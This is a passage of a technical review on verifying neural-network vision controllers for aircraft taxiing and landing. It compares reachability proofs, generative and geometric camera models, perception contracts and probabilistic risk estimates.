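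The guarantee that Ma and colleagues obtained by retraining a taxiing network also relies on a conditional generator, so the same questions apply.

### How the proof fits with the simulator failures

Other groups have made the aircraft leave the runway, but their results do not contradict the proof that it stays on. A counterexample would have to be a run of the same network that starts in a proved cell, updates the steering once a second, receives only images that the generator can produce, and still ends beyond the runway edge. None of the published failures meets all these conditions.

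| Study | Network | Images | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (proof) | Small taxi network | Drawn by a generator trained on 200 m of runway | 10 m |
| Fremont and colleagues | TaxiNet version supplied by Boeing | X-Plane, 2,000 m of runway, 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., six cloud types | 1.5 m |
| Chakraborty and Bansal | A network that follows the design of Katz and colleagues | X-Plane, unaltered, including morning and night | Runway edge |
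| Julian and colleagues | Small taxi network | X-Plane, each pixel changed by 0.028 or more | 10 m |
| Rober and colleagues | Small taxi network | X-Plane, each pixel changed by up to 0.021 | 10 m |

The failures that Fremont and colleagues found differ from the proof in every column of the table. The worst of them occurred at the runway crossing, and a generator can't draw a crossing unless its training pictures include one.

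Chakraborty and Bansal's results come closer, because their network follows the same design and the images were unaltered. But a generator trained on pictures without the misleading side marking would never produce that marking, so a proof based on the generator would not cover the failures the marking caused.

The last two rows concern pixel changes. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, cite the proof and agree that the network and controller keep the aircraft safe from most starting states in ordinary conditions. They then calculated harmful changes of up to 0.021 per pixel, about five brightness steps, that sent the aircraft off the runway. Nearly all images altered this way are outside the set the generator can produce.

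Julian and colleagues had found no failure at 0.027, a larger change. The two experiments started from different states, and Rober and colleagues updated the steering ten times a second instead of once, so a harmful image could affect the steering more often.

Together, the proof and the failures show that the small taxi network steers well enough within the variation the generator learned, and that engineers should focus on what the generator never learned, such as other places, other lighting and changes to individual pixels.

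### Two sources of excess in the calculation

The proof uses an overapproximation, so some arrows on the map represent movements that the aircraft can't make. Cai and colleagues distinguish two causes.

The first is called one-step error, and it comes from taking the extremes of the steering and the heading separately. In the example above, the largest new heading of 2.7° comes from combining the largest old heading with the weakest steering. But the controller steers harder when the heading error is larger. If the calculation accounts for this link, the new heading lies between 0.1° and 2.5°, and the cell gets 12 arrows instead of 14.

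The error over multiple steps comes from rounding each result up to whole cells. The box in the example has a little over half the area of the 14 cells it touches. The next step starts from all 14 cells, including the parts the aircraft can't reach, and rounds up again.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues use what they call composition: they join the equations of motion to the combined network, so that a single analysis runs from the state at one command to the state at the next. They first tried adding the equations as another layer of the network and running a standard verifier on the result, but this failed. The verifier's initial rough bounds on the steering angle were so wide that they included 90°, where the tangent in the heading equation becomes infinite.

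Their second attempt used nnenum, a tool that computes a ReLU network's possible outputs exactly. It describes them as star sets, which are flat-sided shapes that record how each output depends on the inputs. Another program then carries these shapes through the equations of motion, which keeps the link between heading and steering. It approximates the nonlinear terms as linear and adds a margin large enough to cover the error.

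Rounding less often reduces the error that builds up over multiple steps. Cai and colleagues do this by unrolling, which means connecting two copies of the whole loop so that the state after the first second feeds directly into the second copy. They round up to cells only at the end. The latent variables of each copy vary separately, because the image may change from one second to the next.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
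|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composition, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The older method calculates a final region for the aircraft that is 175% larger than the one from the two-step method, so almost two thirds of the older method's region was an artifact of the calculation.

This changes little for the original benchmark, where the larger region was also well inside the runway, but it matters more when there is less room to spare. Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, which should save computing time, and started the aircraft within 9 m and 10° of the centerline. With the older method, and with composition alone, the reachable set extended past the edge of the taxiway after 3 seconds. The two-step method proved the aircraft safe. A second test used a less-trained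 network, which brought the aircraft back more slowly. The older method failed after 15 seconds, while both newer methods succeeded. An engineer with only the older method might have rejected or retrained a safe network.

The computing times are totals over several machines, and the two-step total is equivalent to about 165 days on one machine. The system has two state variables and uses a 128-pixel image. Cai and colleagues did not try three steps at a time on the taxiing system, and they warn that computing time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

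### Faster steering is harder to prove safe

In all these proofs, the controller updates the steering once a second, and the aircraft rolls 5 m between commands. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the older kind of analysis for faster controllers and found that the provable part of the state space shrank, even though a controller that reacts more often would normally keep the aircraft closer to the line.

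| Steering updates per second | Cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Rounding up to cells is enough to explain the zero, so the zero doesn't mean that the aircraft leaves the runway. At a heading of 5°, the aircraft moves sideways by about 4 mm in a hundredth of a second, a fortieth of a cell's width. Some states near the border of the cell cross into the next one, so the map must include an arrow to that cell. The heading also changes by less than a cell, so the map allows it to stay the same. An imaginary aircraft following the arrows can therefore move a whole cell outward every hundredth of a second without turning back. At that rate, 17 m/s, it gets from the centerline to the edge in about 0.6 seconds.

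Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. With 20 updates per second and one-step composition, they could not prove any starting state safe, even with the car far away and almost at rest. When they reduced the rate to 5 updates per second and unrolled three steps, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. The braking was slightly worse at the lower rate, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation.

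ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analyze a controller that steers continuously. A slow controller is easier to verify, but that would be a bad reason for engineers to choose one. For each cell, the researchers fit a linear formula to the steering command and add an uncertainty band wide enough to contain the network's actual command. Standard tools for continuous motion can then calculate where the aircraft might go. Using this method, they find that 84% of the cells are safe.

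This figure is less certain than those from fixed-rate proofs. The team estimated the width of each band from samples, and the argument holds only if the network's output always stays within the band. They tried to check this with two leading verifiers, but the tools returned no result for around 80% of the cells, in some cases after 12 hours. Most of the bands they could check were correct, but in a few cells the output lay about 5% outside the band. The team widened all the bands by 10%, which lowered the figure to 83%, and most cells still could not be checked. Although nobody has proved it, continuous steering is probably safe from most starting states under this camera model.

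### Camera models without latent variables

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables hinder verification because nobody can say which values are realistic, and a wide range makes the reachable sets grow quickly. They therefore use a deterministic world model, a network without latent variables that generates exactly one image for each state. Training penalizes the difference between the generated and true images, with extra weight on the dark pixels that usually show the important objects. It also penalizes the difference between the controller's actions on the two images.

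They tested this on three standard control problems, all with 96×96 images: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum. They did not test it on taxiing. For the pendulum, they proved success for 93% of the starting cells that succeeded in simulation, compared with 76% when a GAN replaced the camera.

Geng and colleagues also try to account for the difference between the camera model and the system it imitates, which the taxiing proofs don't do. They run the system from the same starting points with its own camera and with the model, and record the largest difference between the two paths. From many pairs of runs, they calculate a bound that this difference will stay within on a new run with 95% probability, and they enlarge the proved set by that amount. This had little effect for the car on the hill, but for the pole on the cart, where small errors grow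 quickly, the share of successful cells they could prove fell from 85% to 13%.

These experiments enlarged only the set for the last step, because the goal concerned only where the system ends up. An aircraft has to stay on the runway throughout, so a taxiing proof would need to enlarge the set at every step. The result would also be a probability over random starting points, under the same conditions as the comparison runs.

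A deterministic model of the camera doesn't suit taxiing very well. With only p and θ as inputs, it has to show the dashes of the centerline in one position for each state, or blur them. It could therefore leave out images of the aircraft crossing the line in a gap between two dashes, where the pixel changes that Julian and colleagues found did by far the most damage. An engineer could add the distance along the runway as a third input, but this would make the grid much larger.

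Training with the second kind of error fits the camera model to one particular controller, so after repairing that controller, the engineers may have to train a new camera model as well as repeat the proof.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie them to measurable conditions. Their stochastic world model generates the geometry of the scene from the state, and the latent variables adjust its appearance by rescaling and shifting the brightness of the picture and of the features it is built from. In their color version of the braking task, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, and the model receives the true height with each picture during training. A proof over the whole range can therefore be stated in terms of sun height, whereas a latent range such as −0.8 to 0.8 has no clear physical meaning. For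 a runway, a range of sun heights would be a natural way to address the dim mornings when Boeing's network performed poorly.

For taxiing, the paper uses the same 10,000 images as Katz and colleagues. It measures only how closely each model reproduces 1,002 of them, which the team kept out of the world models' training.

| Camera model for taxiing | Weights | Average pixel error | Structural similarity |
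|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Smaller generator used in the proofs | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The pixel error is again a root-mean-square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares patterns of light and dark, and a perfect copy scores 1. When the world model is the same size as the generator used in the proofs, its pixel error is about 21% lower, even though the generator had the advantage of being trained on the test images.

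The comparison also favors the world models because they are trained to minimize the difference from the true image, which rewards a good average. A GAN is trained to produce varied and convincing images, and the test used only the image at the center of its latent range. A model could do well on this test and still fail to produce less common images, so these figures can't replace a measurement of recall. The error of 0.032 is still larger than the pixel changes that made the small taxi network fail.

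Akinwande and colleagues ran their proofs only on the braking task, because Cai and colleagues had already verified the taxiing benchmark. Their procedure first searches for failures in each cell by simulation. It then tries proofs that need progressively more computation on the remaining cells, including a backward calculation from the collision. The procedure decided all 10,000 cells on the grayscale version of the task, using the same GAN as Cai and colleagues. The earlier analysis had left 3,868 cells undecided, all but one of which turned out to be safe.

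On the color version, with the new world model as the camera, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498 after 550 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The team had not yet analyzed most of the remaining 1,825. The model therefore drew a color street scene well enough to support proofs, even though it was restricted to building blocks that verifiers can handle.

The same approach should be feasible for taxiing because the images are smaller and the scene is simpler. It would need new training images labeled with the time of day, the weather and the position along the runway. The published 8×16 images come from a single stretch of runway. Until someone collects the new images and repeats the proof, the closed-loop guarantees for the small taxi network depend on two latent variables that nobody can translate into lighting or weather conditions.

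## Proofs about landing from the geometry of the runway image

A runway is a flat rectangle of known size, so an engineer can calculate where its edges should appear in the picture for any position of the aircraft, without training images. Proofs about landing can therefore avoid the gaps in a learned camera model.

### One runway corner in the image

An ideal pinhole camera projects each point along a straight line through a tiny hole onto the sensor. Suppose the camera is level and points along the runway. A point X meters to the right of the camera, Y meters below it and Z meters ahead of it then appears at these pixel coordinates:

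u = u₀ + F × X / Z

v = v₀ + F × Y / Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the center of the image and F is the focal length in pixels. The coordinates u and v are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the image, respectively.

For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels takes a 640×480 image of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. The aircraft is 1,000 m short of the runway, 60 m up and 5 m to the right of the centerline. The near left corner of the runway is therefore 25 m to the left of the aircraft, 60 m below it and 1,000 m ahead, so it appears at u = 320 − 25 = 295 and v = 240 + 60 = 300. The far left corner is 4,000 m ahead and appears at about (314, 255). In the image, the left edge of the runway is the straight line between these two pixels.

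The position of a single corner in the image isn't enough to distinguish a change in height from a change in pitch. The near corner moves up by about 17 pixels if the nose drops by 1° or if the aircraft is 17 m lower. The far corner also moves up by 17 pixels if the nose drops, but by only about 4 if the aircraft is lower. An estimator that measures both ends of the line can therefore distinguish the two cases.

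### Turning the camera into network layers

*NNLander-VeriF* uses this geometry to check a network that controls the aircraft directly from the image. The network takes a 16×16 black-and-white picture of the runway's two edge lines and outputs how fast to raise or lower the nose. It has two layers of 128 neurons, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained it to imitate example landings.

As in the taxiing proofs, the aim is one combined network that maps the aircraft's state to a command. ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, so they can't divide exactly by the distance Z. The proofs therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of by its position in meters. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which the network verifier doesn't have to handle.

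The added layers then only have to draw the lines. A pixel is on if a runway line crosses one of its four sides. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the layers can test for a crossing by comparing the signs of pairs of numbers. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|. For 3 and 2, both sides equal 5, but for 3 and −2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 5. ReLUs can compute these absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

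The pixel coordinates determine all the weights, so these layers need no training, and they produce exactly the ideal camera's image. Each line requires 68 ReLUs per pixel. With two lines and a 16×16 image, the camera uses about 35,000 ReLUs, compared with 256 in the controller. A 640×480 image would need about 42 million.

### From a landing to a list of robustness queries

The next step resembles the taxiing proofs. The researchers divided the image coordinates into 4,096 cubes and built a graph showing which cubes the aircraft could reach from each one a tenth of a second later. But Katz and colleagues worked in the opposite order, calculating limits on the command in each cell before building the graph.

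Santa Cruz and Shoukry built graphs for larger and larger variations in the command to find how much it could vary within a cube before the graph allowed an unsafe state. The requirement held up to 1.1 radians per second. They then had to prove that the command within each cube never differs from its value at the center by more than this amount, which is a local robustness query that standard tools can answer.

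Building and checking one graph took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds. The network verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so checking all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days on the same computer. The paper gives run times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and reports that the network is safe.

However, the property is weak. The unsafe region lies around a single point, 800 m along the runway axis and 200 m up, with the nose pitched at 57°, so an aircraft could avoid it and still crash. The paper also formulates more useful requirements, such as reaching the ground with the nose level, but the experiment doesn't test them. The graph check covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The robustness queries were very loose, since they permitted a variation of 1.1 radians (63°) per second.

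The aircraft model is also simple. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always points toward the runway and meets no wind. Resolution is another problem, since shrinking the example image above to 16 pixels across would leave the near end of the runway one pixel wide. The study is best read as showing that a proof can include an exact model of the camera, at least for small images.

### Checking estimates during the approach

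In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry used the same geometry during operation. An unverified network estimates the aircraft's position, and a filter built from the geometry checks each estimate.

The designers divide the possible positions into regions and calculate a mask for each one. The mask contains every pixel that the runway lines could touch from anywhere in the region. During the approach, the filter applies each mask to the camera image, removing every pixel outside the mask. It then tests whether the remaining pixels form a line that the camera could see from that region. Only the correct region should pass. If the network's estimate lies in that region, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system uses the region's center.

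The error can then be at most 4Lδ, where δ is the size of a region in image coordinates and L is the most the aircraft's position can change when those coordinates change by one unit. L is large when the runway is far away. In the first section's example of a 45 m runway seen from 3 km, one pixel corresponded to about 200 m of distance, so regions of half a pixel would give a limit of about 400 m.

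The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the image looks like a runway and no other object or noise falls within the correct region's mask.

The team tested the filter on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used an event-based camera, whose pixels respond only to changes in brightness. The 27 regions covered heights of 0.8 to 1 m, distances of 1.6 to 1.8 m and a pitch of 29° to 40°, with no sideways offset. Calculating the masks took about nine hours. The team recorded 1,320 images, and the paper reports the errors for two of them, 0.0777 and 0.045, without units. If these figures combine the errors in height, distance and pitch (in meters and radians), they aren't very impressive, because the tested range is so small that always guessing its middle would typically give an error of about 0.1.

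The camera also looked down at the model from an angle of about 28°. On a normal 3° approach, the runway appears much flatter, and a small error in the image has a larger effect on the estimated distance.

### An estimator with a built-in error bound

The estimator that Santa Cruz and colleagues trained to meet a proven error bound relies on a fuller camera model. This model covers all six pose quantities and draws filled polygons instead of lines. It draws the markings at the start of a runway, including stripes and numerals, with 19 polygons that have 76 corners in total.

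For training, the program picks a random pose and draws the image that an ideal camera would take there. The network learns to recover the pose from the image. The team then measures its error at every point of a regular grid of poses, and a theorem extends the result to the poses in between:

largest error ≤ (δ + η)(L<sub>c</sub>L<sub>n</sub> + 1) + ε

In this formula, ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L<sub>c</sub> limits how fast the image changes with the pose, L<sub>n</sub> limits how fast the estimate changes with the image, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The reasoning is that every pose has a grid point nearby with a similar image, so the network must give a similar estimate for both. To keep L<sub>n</sub> small, the team penalized large values of it during training and kept every weight between −0.05 and 0.05.

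The runway grid had more than 5.7 million poses, spaced 50 mm apart in position and 5° apart in angle. With ε = 1,963 mm, L<sub>n</sub> = 0.3976, L<sub>c</sub> = 1 and δ = 0, the bound is 50 × 1.3976 + 1,963 ≈ 2,033 mm.

That is a large error for this test, in which the markings were a 30 cm by 10 cm model and the camera was between 1.2 and 4 m away and at most 60 cm off to each side. The table compares the certified bounds with the largest error of an imaginary estimator that ignores the image and always gives the middle of the permitted range. The table also includes the study's other target, a traffic sign.

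| Target and quantity | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound | Always guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway markings, position | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm | 1,637 mm |
| Runway markings, rotation | 24.5° | 31.5° | 20° |
| Traffic sign, position | 375 mm | 434 mm | 816 mm |
| Traffic sign, rotation | 16.0° | 21.8° | 45° |

The runway certificate is therefore weaker than what an engineer already knows from the permitted range, although the traffic-sign certificate is informative. The theorem adds little to the runway's position bound, since the largest grid error makes up 97% of it. A useful certificate for the runway would need a network with smaller worst-case errors.

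The network's typical errors were much smaller, with a median position error of 128 mm on 10,000 random runway poses. The team also tried conventional methods that match known points on the markings to points in the image. One of the best had a median error of 23 mm but gave no usable answer for about 11% of the poses. From further away, neighboring stripes merge in the image, which makes the points hard to match. The markings' outline doesn't help, because a rectangle looks the same when rotated 180 degrees.

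The proof has a gap, although its effect on the figures is probably small. It assumes that a small change in pose can cause only a proportionally small change in the image. But even a tiny movement can flip a pixel in a black-and-white image, so no finite value of L<sub>c</sub> is valid. If a tiny movement flipped 100 pixels, the estimate would shift by at most 0.3976 × √100, or about 4 mm. The value δ = 0 is also uncertain because it comes from comparing poses on the grid, and two poses less than 50 mm apart might still produce the same image.

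### What an ideal image leaves out

All three studies start from an image in which the runway's lines or markings are white and everything else is black. A real camera produces a grayscale or color image, so other software must first identify which pixels are paint. Glare, cloud and worn markings cause errors in this step, before the geometric calculations begin.

*NNLander-VeriF* allows no noise in the image, and the 2023 filter allows it only outside the correct mask. The 2026 estimator tolerates a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image, even if they are clustered together. By the same calculation, 100 wrong pixels add about 4 mm to the bound. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that a large obstruction or a change in the overall lighting exceeds any such limit. The guarantee also ends near touchdown, when the markings start to leave the image.

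Cai and colleagues, who use a learned camera model, object that geometric models don't apply to complex scenes. This objection carries less weight for a runway than for a city street, because runway markings follow published standards. An exact camera model also covers every ideal view of the runway, which a learned one may not. However, it omits lighting, weather, wear and anything that blocks the view.

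### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois instead uses perception contracts, an approach that can account for light and weather. A perception contract states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth at each position. The researchers prove that the aircraft is safe as long as every estimate meets the contract. They then run the network on many images and count how often its estimates meet the contract. The approach doesn't analyze the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size.

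A simplified controller shows how a contract follows from a safety requirement. Suppose the aircraft is x meters to the side of the centerline, the estimate is wrong by e meters, and the controller removes half of the estimated offset at each step. The new offset is x − (x + e)/2, or (x − e)/2, which is at most (|x| + |e|)/2. If the aircraft must stay within 4 m of the centerline, each step is safe as long as

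|e| ≤ 8 − |x|

This is a perception contract. It permits an error of 8 m when the aircraft is on the centerline, but only 4 m when the aircraft is 4 m away from it.

The idea goes back to Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a study partly funded by Boeing. They tested it on a road vehicle that follows its lane and a farm robot that follows rows of corn. In parts of the state space, more than 90% of the sampled estimates stayed within the safe limits. Surprisingly, the networks' estimates often fell outside the limits in some of the safest states, such as when the vehicle was centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead.

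This is probably because some proofs require the vehicle never to move farther from the centerline. In the example above, this stricter rule would change the contract to |e| ≤ |x|, which allows no error on the centerline.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later developed algorithms that generate contracts automatically, and tested them on the same two kinds of vehicle. The contracts also performed well on new images recorded while the systems were running.

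### Finding the light in which a landing is safe

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to a landing system they built with industry partners. The system estimates the aircraft's pose from known points on the runway in simulated camera images. The aircraft descends along a 3° path from about 2.3 km out, and must abandon the landing if it leaves a series of boxes that get smaller toward the runway.

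The team varied two conditions, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, where 1.0 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway ranged from about −6° to 34°. Their algorithm looks for a range of conditions in which it can prove the landing safe:

1. It samples positions and light conditions, runs the vision system on the images, and fits a contract that contains at least 91% of the estimates.
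2. It calculates every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates meet this contract.
3. If all these positions lie inside the boxes, the proof is complete.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample.
5. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting positions, removes the light conditions with the largest errors, and starts again with a new contract.

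For starting positions in a space 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, the algorithm succeeded after 12 rounds. The remaining set of light conditions had an irregular shape.

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Most angles | Largely removed |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14° to 23° | Kept, because the sun makes up for the dim light |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 14° to 23° | Removed, because glare hides the runway points |
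| Above 1.15 | Most angles | Largely removed |

An engineer testing one condition at a time would probably have missed the glare region, because its ambient light is nearly normal. The dim region the algorithm kept would be just as easy to overlook. A rule such as "use only in good light" would permit some unsafe landings and forbid some safe ones.

Simulated landings supported the result. All 30 random approaches in the permitted light stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions left them. With a larger set of starting positions, at heights of 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulations from that part of the set failed.

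The team also applied the algorithm to a racing drone, with fog and dim light as the conditions. The drone completed all 20 test runs in the conditions the algorithm kept and failed 19 of 20 in those it removed.

### How much the contract proves

The proof holds only if every estimate meets the contract, but the team required only 90% to meet it. About 40,000 samples were enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 90% of estimates do so under the sampled conditions. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of estimates met the contract. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so on average about 14 per landing broke the contract, which means the proof, strictly speaking, didn't cover a typical simulated landing.

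The aircraft still landed safely every time, and only one of the 30 paths left the calculated set of positions. Isolated bad estimates evidently did little harm, but the contract doesn't limit how many can occur in a row. The 30 safe landings alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

Later work on road vehicles shows that such contract violations can compromise safety. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used contracts in reverse, working out during driving which true positions could have led to a given estimate. The controller then acted as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of these positions. This prevented 33 of 45 simulated safety violations in various weather conditions. The researchers attribute the other 12 to network estimates that fell outside what the contract allowed.

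Li, Yang and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may fail if conditions in use are distributed differently from the sampled ones. Their simulated aircraft flies at 10 m/s (about 19 knots), slower than almost any piloted airplane can fly. An engineer can easily calculate the angle of the sun at an airport but can't measure the simulator's ambient light value there.

A follow-up study, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), used Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, as well as simulated images. It replaced the boxes with a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from its intended path and must keep falling. The number may stop falling once the aircraft is within about 3.6 m of the path, so the contract doesn't require perfect estimates there. For both kinds of images,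 the method found a range of conditions in which the aircraft provably approaches the path if the estimates meet the contract.

An engineer could combine contracts with the exact geometry by sampling only the network's errors in locating the runway's corners. The projection equations would then convert those errors into meters. The engineer could reuse the same sampled errors for runways of other widths if the lighting and paint condition were similar.

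## Estimating the risk of leaving the taxiway from measured errors

A perception contract doesn't quantify the danger when a network's estimates violate it, but an engineer who knows how often the network makes each kind of mistake can calculate that danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues, a group that included Boeing, replaced the camera and the 24-layer version of TaxiNet with a table of measured errors, then calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

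### A table in place of the camera

Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The team divided positions into five cells, each 3.2 m wide, which together reach 8 m to either side of the centerline. They divided headings into three cells, each about 23° wide. Then they counted how often the network's estimate fell into each cell. The result is a confusion matrix, which many developers already produce when they evaluate a network. For heading, it looks like this:

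| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The size of the table depends only on the number of cells, so the method works for a network of any size.

The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. Turning away from straight ahead changes the heading by one cell and moves the aircraft one cell sideways. Turning back straightens the aircraft without moving it sideways. If an aircraft has already turned right and turns right again, it exceeds the 35° limit. If it moves outward from an outermost cell, it leaves the taxiway.

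The whole system is now a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the total probability of all paths that lead to a failure. This took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop for a horizon of 30 steps.

### The first moves worked out by hand

The paper doesn't contain the following calculation, but all the numbers come from its tables and code. The aircraft starts on the centerline, pointing straight. From there, the network places it in the center with probability 0.842, to the right with probability 0.148 and to the left with probability 0.010. The controller then follows these rules:

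| Estimated position | Heading straight | Heading left | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of center | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Center | Go straight | Turn right | Turn left |
| Right of center | Turn left | Go straight | Turn left |

Three combinations of estimates make the aircraft go straight, which is the correct command:

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 ≈ 0.61

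The same method gives 0.27 for an unnecessary right turn and 0.12 for an unnecessary left turn.

After a right turn, the aircraft is one cell to the right and points right. It turns too far if the controller now orders another right turn. The usual cause would be that the network places it in the center (0.339) and judges it to be turned left (0.107). With the rarer combinations, the probability is 0.037. The chance of turning too far by the second move is therefore

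0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. The path through a left turn adds almost nothing, because the network rarely misjudges an aircraft that points left. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves, such as a right turn followed by two commands to go straight, and has a probability of about 0.9% by the third.

These percentages depend heavily on the coarse cells. An aircraft pointing 11° to the right counts as straight, and in the model it stays in its cell as long as the command is to go straight. At 5 m/s, a real aircraft at that heading would drift about 1 m sideways every second. A single turn in the model changes the heading by a whole cell, while TaxiNet's real controller can make small corrections. The model also treats position and heading errors as independent. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting how often an aircraft would leave a taxiway.

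### Weak spots in the network

The table shows developers where the network needs better training data. The network put 84% of center images in the correct cell, but only 25% of far-left images and 36% of far-right images. The team attributes this to training mainly on runs in which the aircraft followed the centerline. The errors at the edges are also dangerous, because the network placed 38% of far-left images in the center, which makes the controller less likely to steer back. Only 398 of the 11,108 test images came from the far left, so the error rates there are less certain.

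The network also recognized left headings much more reliably than right ones, possibly because of the camera's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training it on more examples of the cases it handles poorly.

They add that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left side of the taxiway for the right. This is nearly true for position, where the network made only eight such mistakes in about 7,000 off-center images, but not for heading. In 211 of the 1,972 images where the aircraft was heading right, the network judged it to be heading left, and this mistake accounts for nearly all the risk of turning too far in the calculation above.

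### The effect of a run-time guard

The team then added a guard that checks each image against rules for bad estimates, which Prophecy mined from a separate set of 5,554 images. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Position in the correct cell | 62.4% | 65.8% |
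| Heading in the correct cell | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Right heading judged as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |

PRISM computed lower probabilities of both kinds of failure with the guard. With the new table, the hand calculation gives a probability of about 0.4% for turning too far by the second move, down from 1%. The guard rejected 135 of the 211 images in which the network had confused right with left, which explains most of this drop.

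The guard improves average accuracy only modestly but reduces risk by more, which shows that it matters which errors a guard removes. Almost a quarter of the headings it accepts are still in the wrong cell.

### Margins of error

The probabilities in the table come from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the risk. They used the tool FACT, which derives a formula for the probability of failure in which each table entry is an unknown. It then finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take, given how many images support each entry.

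The formula grows quickly with the number of steps. Within a two-hour limit, the team could reach a horizon of only four steps, which allows three moves in the published code. They also left out every mistake that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Finding no cases in 2,101 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In a test with a shorter horizon, including such mistakes hardly changed the interval.

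The crucial error, mistaking right for left, occurred in 211 of 1,972 images, which gives its rate a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That would change the 1% risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, this margin holds only if each image is an independent sample. Images for training and testing taxiing networks usually come from simulated runs, in which neighboring frames look much alike. If the 1,972 images consisted of groups of ten nearly identical ones, they would amount to only about 200 independent samples, and the margin would be three times as wide.

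### Errors that persist

The team states two assumptions, that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. Using a Markov chain adds a third. The model draws a new error from the table at every step, so it assumes that a mistake in one image has no influence on the error in the next. But real errors often have causes that last. For example, the aircraft's shadow, which confused the TaxiNet version that Fremont and colleagues tested, stays in the picture as the aircraft rolls forward.

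As a simplified example, suppose that half of all taxi runs have a shadow. With a shadow, the network classifies a straight heading as left 60% of the time and a right heading as left 20% of the time. Without a shadow, it makes neither mistake. Over all images, the error rates are 30% and 10%, close to those in the real table, and the model multiplies them to get a 3% chance of both mistakes in a row. The true chance is half of 60% × 20%, or 6%.

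The gap widens for failures that need a longer series of mistakes. If each estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of ten wrong estimates in a row is one in ten billion. If the errors instead come from a shadow that makes every estimate wrong in one run out of ten, the probability is one in ten.

The guard's low abort rate depends on the same assumption. It rejects about 18% of images, so the probability of ten independent rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the system photographs the same shadow from the same spot, it will probably reject the second picture as well. In the extreme case where every retry has the same result, the system would abort at 18% of its steps.

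Persistent errors can also lower the risk. A constant 2 m offset is harmless under the 8 m limit, while random errors of the same size might occasionally combine to push the aircraft further out. Whether the computed risk is too high or too low therefore depends on which errors persist and how the controller reacts to them.

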